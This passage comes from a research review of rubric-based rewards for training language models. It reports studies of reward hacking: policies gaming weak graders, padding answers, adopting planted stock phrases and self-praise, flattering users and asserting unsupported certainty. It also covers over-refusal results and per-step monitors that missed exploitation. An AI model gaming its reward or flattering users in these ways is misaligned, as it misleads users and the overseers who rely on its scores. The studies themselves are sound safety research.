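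The evidence from *Rubrics as Rewards* covers only medicine and science, and only 377 of its 20,166 medical examples were about medical ethics. The overall HealthBench score doesn't show whether the policy improved on that benchmark's conduct criteria.

### Checklists against preference reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), unlike Gunjal and colleagues, compared rubrics with a preference reward model in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had a model write a checklist for each. They first gave the model responses of varying quality, then had it list the ways a response could fail.

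The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each instruction. A larger model scored each response on each checklist item 25 times, and the researchers averaged these scores. For items that a program could check, such as whether a word appears, they also ran the program. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy with DPO to prefer the response with the higher total score. For comparison, they selected and labeled pairs with two preference reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, instead of the checklist scores.

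| Test | What it measures | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Responses that pass every programmed check | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench | Responses that satisfy every constraint | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | Share of requirements met | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Comparisons with a baseline model | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
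| AlpacaEval | Comparisons with a baseline model | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved the policy on all five benchmarks, but the paper's title overstates their advantage. The checklist-trained policy did best on the three tests that check requirements, and the Skywork-trained policy did best on the two that compare whole responses, so each did best on the tests that resembled its training reward.

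Length accounts for some of Skywork's lead over checklists on AlpacaEval, which falls from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, however, correcting for style widens the lead from 0.5 points to 1.9. People did not judge the final responses in any of these tests.

In an early version of the method, the policy also sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added to every checklist a criterion that required a direct answer in a suitable tone, without irrelevant material.

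### Stronger comparisons from 2026

In the most direct test from 2026, Jia and colleagues replaced a preference reward model with a grader that follows written principles and reported consistent gains after training. Because this grader compares two responses on each criterion, the result supports using written criteria but does not show that scoring responses separately is better than comparing them.

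Other 2026 studies test the rewards without training a policy on them. They apply each reward to responses whose ranking is already known and count how often it ranks the better one first. The table shows their safety results alongside those of Viswanathan and colleagues.

| Source | Benchmark | Skywork reward model | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | RewardBench | 93.0 | 71.4 |
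| *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) | RewardBench | 95.7 | 82.8 |
| *Support Vector Rubrics* | RewardBench 2 | 96.7 | 72.4 |
| Weng and colleagues | RewardBench 2 | 96.7 | 92.2 |

The preference reward model scores higher in every row of the table. On precise instructions, however, written criteria score higher, at 81.9 to 64.1 in *Support Vector Rubrics* and 71.0 to 66.2 in the study by Weng and colleagues.

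Skywork's training on safety comparisons explains part of the safety gap. The source of the criteria may matter too, because a checklist taken from a user's instruction mostly tests whether the user got what they wanted. For the antidepressant question, the checklist might include "Does the response tell the user they did the right thing?", and Response A would pass. To reward good conduct, a rubric needs criteria from a source other than the request.

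Weng and colleagues got the best safety score among methods that use written criteria, but they combined a rubric with an overall rating and programmed checks. The same grader scored 90.5 without the rubric or the checks, so most of its accuracy on safety did not come from written criteria.

These results may not predict what a policy would learn. Viswanathan and colleagues found that Skywork and ArmoRM ranked responses better than checklists did but often produced worse policies when used as rewards. Weng and colleagues also trained four models with their combined reward, and the models' average scores on tests of instruction following, writing and general helpfulness rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. They compared these models only with the versions from before this training, so it is unclear whether a preference reward model would have done as well.

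Whether training seems to have helped can depend on the test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. Graders given the rubrics preferred the trained model, while graders without them preferred the original.

Few studies ask people to judge the trained model's output. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) did so for short stories. It rewarded each story according to the share of other samples it beat on each criterion, and introduced the criteria one at a time. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

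In a similar comparison, GPT-5.2 preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time. The figure was 57.5% for a model trained with Gunjal and colleagues' method. But on a benchmark that gives stories absolute scores, the two trained models scored almost the same, at 80.9 and 80.3, while the original scored 77.0. The comparisons may have detected a difference that the absolute scores missed, or they may have favoured the method that trained on comparisons.

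One small experiment suggests that rubric rewards don't have to make responses longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model for 50 steps to follow instructions. At the best checkpoint, the model's average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while its responses became a third shorter. The score gain is weak evidence that the model improved, because the researchers chose the checkpoint using the same 81 prompts on which they measured the gain.

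### Training refusals, honesty and character

The most direct comparison of rubric-based and preference-based rewards for conduct is in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). OpenAI researchers described good and bad refusals in short statements, such as "the response contains a brief apology" or "the response judges the user". A model grader estimated whether each statement was true of a response. The researchers then added a weighted sum of these estimates to the reward from a preference model trained for helpfulness.

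The paper compares this method with one that learned safety from human feedback. The score combined how well each model avoided unsafe answers and how well it avoided unnecessary refusals. In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules scored 97.1. The model trained on human feedback scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too many harmless requests.

This is good evidence that written criteria can teach a model when and how to refuse, if the developer has already decided what a good refusal is. OpenAI's policy determined both the rules and what counted as an unnecessary refusal, so the test favoured the rules. The method also relied on a preference model for helpfulness, so it doesn't show that criteria could replace comparisons altogether.

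OpenAI changed its approach to refusals for GPT-5 in 2025. The reward, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalised answers that broke OpenAI's written safety policies, with larger penalties for worse violations. Safe answers earned more reward for being more helpful, and a refusal could count as helpful if it offered a safe alternative. A criterion based only on whether the model refused would not have distinguished a refusal that offered a safe alternative from one that didn't.

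In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a report on whether it had obeyed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and this reward did not affect the reward for the answer. The model could therefore admit a fault without losing the reward its faulty answer had earned. This removes one reason to lie in the report, but it doesn't directly make the answer more honest.

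*Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes rules that forbid a response from opening with praise for the user or the question, or from explaining why it is a good response. The model compared its own responses using these and other criteria. The report warns that the rules may favour confident answers even when a question is uncertain, partly because they also discourage disclaimers.

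Character is harder to break down into criteria. When Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses. The written values guide these relative judgements without having to be turned into a checklist. Anthropic did not report in the announcement how Claude's character would have differed with rubric rewards or with human comparisons alone.

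## How models exploit rubric rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its rubric reward without a matching improvement in its answers. This can happen in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the response may meet every criterion but be bad in a way the rubric doesn't mention. A more careful grader would prevent the first problem, but only a better rubric would prevent the second.

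### Credit for criteria the response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same responses on the same criteria but did not influence training. On the model's responses before GRPO training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% of both.

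Every 25 training steps, the researchers picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) ÷ (weight of all new credits)

If a policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject four of those credits, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a credit counts as sound if even one panel member accepts it.

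| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader and medical prompts, the rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters.

A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy is learning to exploit the grader, because once real improvement slows, chance grading mistakes make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more common than before. The rewards are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run, the weak grader's reward kept rising until the end, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. The policy was still better than the untrained model, so the main harm from exploitation was that it wasted the second half of training.

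HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong grader, it reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that level.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 describe why the graders wrongly gave credit in each of 53,447 cases, and had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The examples in the table are invented.

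| Grading error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several requirements | 36.0% | Crediting "warns about withdrawal and names a symptom" for the warning alone |
| Treating something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | Crediting "tells the user to contact the prescriber" because the response mentions a doctor |
| Accepting a related point in place of the required one | 29.4% | Crediting "warns about stopping abruptly" for a remark about side effects |

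The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. In about a third of all cases, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted a response that did only one. Splitting such criteria should prevent many of these mistakes, although the researchers did not test this.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary responses poorly predicts how much a policy can exploit it. On responses from older GPT-4 models, the weak grader had a macro-F1 of 76.3 against medical experts, and the strong grader had 80.2. Yet the two graders differed sevenfold in mistaken credits during training.

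### Higher scores and worse answers

Using a strong grader did not solve the second problem. On 500 medical prompts, the panel's three models compared the final trained model's responses with the untrained model's. They chose the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without it. When judging without the rubric, they also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

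| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content, which are harder to foresee, carried only 8.6%.

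The policy therefore had an incentive to add material. Its responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of "presence" criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "absence" criteria fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Accuracy probably fell mainly because longer answers contain more claims that can be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that these correlations don't establish the cause.

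*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up points. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its score on the HealthBench criteria written for each conversation from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on the physicians' consensus criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

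The researchers then kept the wording of the training criteria but grouped them, and gave a group's points only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria, whereas cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none. Their full method also withholds a group's points for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with it scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model.

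Extra material raises the reward both because nothing penalises it and because a weighted sum lets it make up for a missing decision. In a test before any training, naming one more relevant item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

### Whether rubric-free judges are a fair standard

The claim that the medical policy got worse depends on judges who did not see the rubric but had criteria of their own. Their instructions described levels of completeness, correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety. Under these instructions, a brief answer with no mistakes should beat a long list that contains several. The instructions are in effect a general rubric whose author had already decided that padding and errors should count heavily.

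The correctness scale also works against long answers, because it counts false claims instead of measuring their share. One or two false claims give a 5, and three or four give a 3. A response with 10 claims, one false, would score 5, while a response with 30 claims, three false, would score 3, although 10% of the claims are false in both. Counting false claims may be the right standard for a patient, who could act on any of the three, but choosing that standard is a value judgment.

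The decline was smaller on HealthBench conversations, where the rubric-free judges' overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. They preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts where a majority vote produced a winner both with and without the rubric. The policy's responses also grew less on these prompts, to about 3,400 characters.

Rubric-free judges can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared answers from a trained and an untrained model. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. But in science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%, so whether training appeared to help would depend on the judge.

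Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges at least agreed with each other about the medical policy, and a fall in correctness and relevance is a serious concern. The largest fall in the table is in conciseness, but how much that matters depends more on how much detail a reader wants. The researchers checked the judges against human experts only on individual criteria, so we don't know whether clinicians would prefer the untrained model's answers.

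### When exploitation begins

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a grader's biases, so it is hard to tell when a policy starts to exploit one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a training environment in which the researchers plant a known bias. The reward is a normal rubric score plus 0.5 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the response. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following prompts and on HealthBench, with one planted bias per run.

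They could then compare the biased reward with the clean one. They dated the start of exploitation to the step at which the share of high-scoring responses with the feature and the gap between the two rewards had both passed set thresholds.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | None seen | Step 68 |
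| Praise for the response itself | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | None seen |

The researchers attribute the differences to how often each feature already appeared in good responses. During the first 60 steps on HealthBench, the odds of finding a blessing were about the same in successful and unsuccessful responses (a ratio of 1.02). For self-praise, the ratio was 0.57. Training for quality therefore made self-praise rarer at first, and the policy took longer to discover that it raised the reward. On both sets of prompts, the policy took longer to exploit features with lower ratios. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only six runs.

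Exploitation also erased most or all of the gain from training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. It scored only 43.2 after training with the bonus for blessings, and 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, and a real grader's biases are probably weaker and mixed together. The researchers varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 and found that the features with lower ratios still took longer. They also built a model-based detector that uses the training logs but not the clean reward. It identified the start of exploitation in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that checked each step separately missed it in three of the six, possibly because a stock phrase can look harmless in one response and become suspicious only when it appears everywhere.

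### The same rise and fall with preference rewards

Preference reward models have a longer record of this problem, usually called over-optimisation. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran experiments using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts how they tracked the gold reward against K, the KL divergence between the policy being trained and the original model. The gold reward first rose roughly in proportion to √K, so doubling the gain required four times the divergence, and then it declined.

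The experiment's gold standard was itself a model, so the results show how two reward models diverge and only suggest how far a policy would drift from what people want. Later work has found the pattern in other kinds of preference training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a 2024 study that found the same rise and fall in direct methods with no separate reward model. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports over-optimisation in DPO and when a developer uses a reward to pick among finished responses. Over-optimisation can begin before training completes one pass through the data.

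Rubric rewards can follow the same curve. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on HealthBench's hardest conversations. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In a similar run on science prompts, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the graders could not explain this divergence, but a grader that became stricter as the responses changed could.

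These experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show whether rubrics or preference models fail sooner. But rubrics make the failure easier to diagnose, because Mahmoud and colleagues could see which kinds of criteria their policy had learned to satisfy.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Rubric Dropout removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. It removes the same criteria for all responses to a prompt so that their scores remain comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion adds nothing to the score when that criterion is missing. The table shows the scores Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave Qwen3-8B. The late average covers steps 400 to 600.

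| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and hardly changed the peak. Training without dropout and stopping at the peak would have given a better policy than any dropout run averaged late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

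The medical gains may be partly luck, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. The largest of these gains was for a 4-billion-parameter model, which went from 23.2 without dropout to 26.2 with half the criteria dropped. When they repeated the dropout run, it scored 23.1. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are considerably larger and so more convincing.

Random dropping often leaves a near-copy of a dropped criterion. If two criteria require the same warning and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain is relative to the weak repeat run, but against the earlier run Block Dropout would have been slightly worse.

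When rubrics score conduct, dropout can omit a criterion that should probably count at every step, such as one against encouraging self-harm. These experiments did not test that risk. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting such criteria as a possible extension.

### Repairing the rubric and stopping early

Dropout does not add criteria that the rubric is missing. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find these omissions before training begins. In their method, RubricArmor, a model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. In one example, the response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision only if the defective response now loses points and a reviewing model approves. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

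RubricArmor's repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. On the safety set, the gain over rubrics written in one attempt was smaller, from 89.9% to 91.6%. The researchers then trained three policies with several kinds of generated rubrics, and RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

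The researchers did not track exploitation during training. Their evidence on reward hacking, which they call indirect, is that the gains held up after corrections for length and style. The method also depends on a model recognising the defect. This is easy when the defect is a factual error, such as placing Paris in Asia, but a model that prefers flattering responses may not recognise flattery as a defect.

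Stopping early needs a signal that the policy can't inflate by fooling the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap. They show the policy the rubric, have it write responses, and then measure how probable those same responses are for the policy with and without the rubric in view:

gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with it)

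The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write, without seeing the criteria, what it would write if it could see them. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The weak grader's reward never indicated when to stop training.

The benefit was small, however. For the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The gap also measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show that the rubric has left something out. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until the end of the medical run, even though the rubric-free judges rated the resulting policy below the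 untrained model.

### What exploiting a conduct rubric would look like

None of these experiments trained a policy on a rubric mainly about care, restraint or honesty. Much of what follows is therefore inference from results on medical and science questions.

The best evidence concerns recited caveats. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, criteria requiring safety disclaimers improved more than any other category, from 25.6% met to 60.4%. The policy had learned to add disclaimers, but the rubric-free judges' safety rating fell slightly over the same period. The researchers note that boilerplate can satisfy such criteria, but they did not measure how much of the new text was boilerplate.

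The antidepressant rubric would be easy to exploit in this way. Suppose a policy writes: "Well done for listening to your body. Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. The decision is yours. Does your prescriber know?" This response meets all three positive criteria and avoids the penalty, because the warning arguably qualifies the endorsement. It scores 1.0, against 0.7 for Response B, but it opens with the praise the user was hoping for and gives no advice on what to do if symptoms appear.

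Empathy could become formulaic just as easily. A criterion such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" rewards one sympathetic sentence, whether or not the rest of the answer takes those feelings into account. The closest evidence comes from CHERRL, where a policy answering health questions learned to exploit a bonus for blessings sooner than any other bonus. A policy can therefore pick up a warm phrase quickly when the reward for it is large. None of these studies measured whether an ordinary empathy criterion would have the same effect.

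A grader who reads one response at a time would struggle to catch this. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" may be kind in one conversation but hollow if the model repeats it in a thousand. Yang, Guo and colleagues found that when they trained without dropout, responses late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. A developer could look for similar repetition in a model's conduct by counting sentences that recur across responses. They could also test prompts where the usual caveat is wrong, such as one from a user whose doctor has already supervised the withdrawal.

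*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether rubrics can be exploited where honesty is concerned, though it involved no training. Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 questions that ask for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer intended to score as highly as possible. Depending on which model wrote them, 8% to 26% of the rubrics gave an answer with unsupported claims at least as many points as an honest one.

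To answer one question, a model had to give the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, but the evidence contained no such figure. One criterion in the rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials proved a lack of effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence contained no figure scored 36. Training on that rubric would therefore reward a policy for sounding certain.

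Qin and colleagues caution that the rates depend on how a model checks for unsupported claims. On 45 harder questions, three versions of that check gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67% for the same rubrics and answers. Claude could also read the rubrics, whereas a policy has to discover by trial and error what raises its reward. The results therefore show that a model can exploit the rubrics, but not how often a policy would learn to do so in training.

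A developer who notices one of these habits can add a criterion against it, such as "expresses sympathy only where it fits the user's situation". But this criterion is harder to mark than "expresses sympathy", and graders already make many of their mistakes by accepting responses that only come close to meeting a criterion. Filling a gap in a conduct rubric may therefore give the policy a new grading error to exploit.

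## Formats that combine criteria and comparison

Several recent methods try to combine the transparency of a rubric with the ability of pairwise comparison to pick up differences that no criterion covers. They either use comparisons to find criteria or use criteria to guide a comparison.

### How much better criteria help a comparison

Zhang and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the criteria for judging RubricBench's misleading pairs. The table shows the accuracy of five of the seven models they tested.

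| Grader | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

All seven models scored 22 to 28 points higher with human criteria than with their own. Rubrics made much less difference to comparisons in *MENLO* and *WebDevJudge*, but those pairs were not chosen to mislead a grader.

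Having the models write more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%, when it used 32 of its own rubrics per prompt instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria per prompt and 85.3% with eight. The five rubric-generation methods tested recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they produced matched no human criterion.

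Some of the missing criteria concerned honesty. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded a response that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the calculation, so it favoured a response that assumed 3%.

The gap was widest on safety. With one rubric method, Gemini 3 Flash judged 25.3% of the safety pairs correctly using its own criteria and 91.3% using human criteria, although there were only about 80 such pairs. Human criteria may have done better partly because human preferences also determined which response counted as better. Even with human criteria, graders sometimes noted that a response failed an essential criterion and then chose it anyway because it explained things better.

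### Learning criteria from preferences

People can't write criteria for every prompt, so some researchers extract them from existing preference data. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues show a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and ask what separates the two responses. The model writes a rubric of "hard rules", which restate explicit requirements such as a paragraph limit, and "principles", which describe less explicit qualities such as originality. It then judges the same pair using the rubric. If it picks the rejected response, the researchers discard the rubric.

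Two small models were trained on the surviving rubrics. One writes a rubric from the prompt alone, and the other uses that rubric to compare two responses. Together, the two 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 on tests of agreement with preferences, compared with 57.7 for the same base model without this training and 61.7 for the best alternative of similar size.

They also used these judgments to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. The resulting policy did well both on tests of requirements and on comparisons of whole responses. On IFEval, which tests requirements, it scored 73.9, against 72.6 for Viswanathan and colleagues' checklists and 68.0 for the Skywork reward model. On AlpacaEval, which compares whole responses, it scored 47.0, against 36.2 for checklists and 44.8 for Skywork, but correcting for length removed its lead over Skywork (41.3 against 41.5).

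*Support Vector Rubrics* describes a method that collects criteria from many pairs in one shared bank and learns how much each should count. For a given prompt, the margin between two responses is

F = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢΔᵢ

Here wᵢ is the general importance of criterion i, αᵢ is its relevance to the prompt, and Δᵢ is a model's verdict on the two responses. Δᵢ starts at 1 if only the first response passes, −1 if only the second passes, and 0 if they get the same mark. It then rises by 0.25 if the first response is better on that criterion, or falls by 0.25 if the second is. Training adjusts the weights so that F is positive when the first response is preferred. The loss is the same as in a Bradley–Terry model, with F as the gap in strength between the responses.

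Suppose Response B warns about withdrawal and is the only one to pass a criterion with a combined weight αw of 0.8. Both responses pass a second criterion with a combined weight of 0.4, but the flattering Response A does better on it. B's margin is 0.8 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.9, which corresponds to a 71% chance that people prefer B.

The method then focuses on pairs that it gets wrong or barely gets right. For each pair, a model writes a plausible but worse response, and the method derives more criteria from whatever the current bank fails to separate. The idea comes from support vector machines, which draw the boundary between two classes using the cases closest to it. After three rounds, the bank held 1,024 criteria. The grader uses six of them for each prompt, chosen before it sees any response.

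With these criteria, GPT-OSS-120B was 82.8% accurate on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using its own criteria and 83.1% using human ones. Replacing the learned weights with equal weights for the six selected criteria reduced accuracy to 64.3%.

The learned and human criteria led to different results on 27% of the pairs, and each set was right on about half of those, so the 0.3-point gap doesn't mean that the method rediscovered the human criteria. The comparison may also favour the learned criteria, because they came from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset that also supplied some of RubricBench's pairs. The researchers removed overlapping text, but the learned criteria could still reflect the tastes of the same annotators.

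### Adding criteria during training

A fixed rubric can't anticipate every habit that a policy picks up in training. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a response that announces "The following advice is the most relevant", which can fool a grader into believing that it is. Their method looks for such habits at every training step:

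1. The current policy and a control policy each write eight responses to a prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A model compares the responses in pairs and lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A grader scores each response separately on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

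The comparison only finds criteria, so the reward is still an ordinary rubric score. The researchers justify adding criteria with a bound on the error in each training step. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known and missing criteria, then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ C · Σ|w_missing|

The left side is the distance between the ideal update and the one the rubric produces, and C depends on the policy. Adding a criterion lowers the bound if the criterion belongs to the true standard, but adding one that rewards the wrong thing can make the update worse.

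The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 1,500 general prompts. The first column of scores uses human-written criteria for prompts outside the training set.

| Reward | Human criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Human rubric | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
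| Plus criteria from pairs, original model as control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, previous step as control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses clearly beat criteria drawn from single responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the two were about equal on the human criteria. Length accounts for most of the improvement on AlpacaEval, where the best policy gained 25 points over the original model before the length correction and only 2.2 after it. Rezaei and colleagues report that some of the new criteria discouraged excessive detail, but evidently these did not stop responses from getting longer.

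For conduct, the choice of control could matter more than these scores suggest. If a policy gradually becomes more flattering, its responses will differ little from those of the previous step, and comparing the two may not reveal the change. The original model is a better control for this kind of drift, unless it was already flattering.

### Writing criteria for each pair

The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues goes further and writes new criteria for every comparison. A document called a meta-rubric tells the grader how to choose criteria, which to prioritise and which failures are non-negotiable. The grader lists the differences between two responses, writes weighted criteria based on them, and gives each criterion a score from −2 to 2, where a positive number favours the first response. A program then calculates the weighted average:

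s = Σₖ wₖvₖ ÷ Σₖ wₖ

Here vₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The grader judges each pair in both orders, and the system records "Same" if the verdicts conflict. During training, the system compares each response with one chosen at random from the same group rather than with every other response.

Programs separately check requirements such as word limits. These checks can act as vetoes or as additions to the reward:

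reward = s + γ(checks passed − checks failed)

With γ at 0.5, a response loses 1 point by failing a check instead of passing it, so a response that fails but is much better in other ways can still beat one that passes. A veto would prevent that. But a program can't check whether a response is honest or kind, so non-negotiable failures of conduct exist only as instructions in the meta-rubric, which the grader has to interpret.

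Averaged over five tests, the same policy scored 68.4 when trained with a preference reward model, 69.4 with the meta-rubric and separate scoring, and 71.3 with the full comparison system. The last two rewards share the same principles, so the difference between them is useful evidence for comparison. However, the evidence comes from a single policy, and the gain was uneven. The full system did much better than the reward model on JudgeMark-v2, which tests models as judges (54.4 against 43.8). It did slightly worse on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding and the closest of the five to measuring conduct (81.2 against 82.2).

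Jia and colleagues also say that the trained model gives clearer opinions and hedges less, and they consider this an improvement. Clearer opinions with less hedging may suit a film review, but they are harder to defend when a daughter asks whether to tell her dying father that the business has failed.

Kimi K2 also used written criteria to compare pairs of its own responses. Because it wrote both, a general preference for its own writing shouldn't decide the winner. But a model that doesn't recognise a subtle kind of flattery won't penalise it in either response.

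### What learned criteria reward

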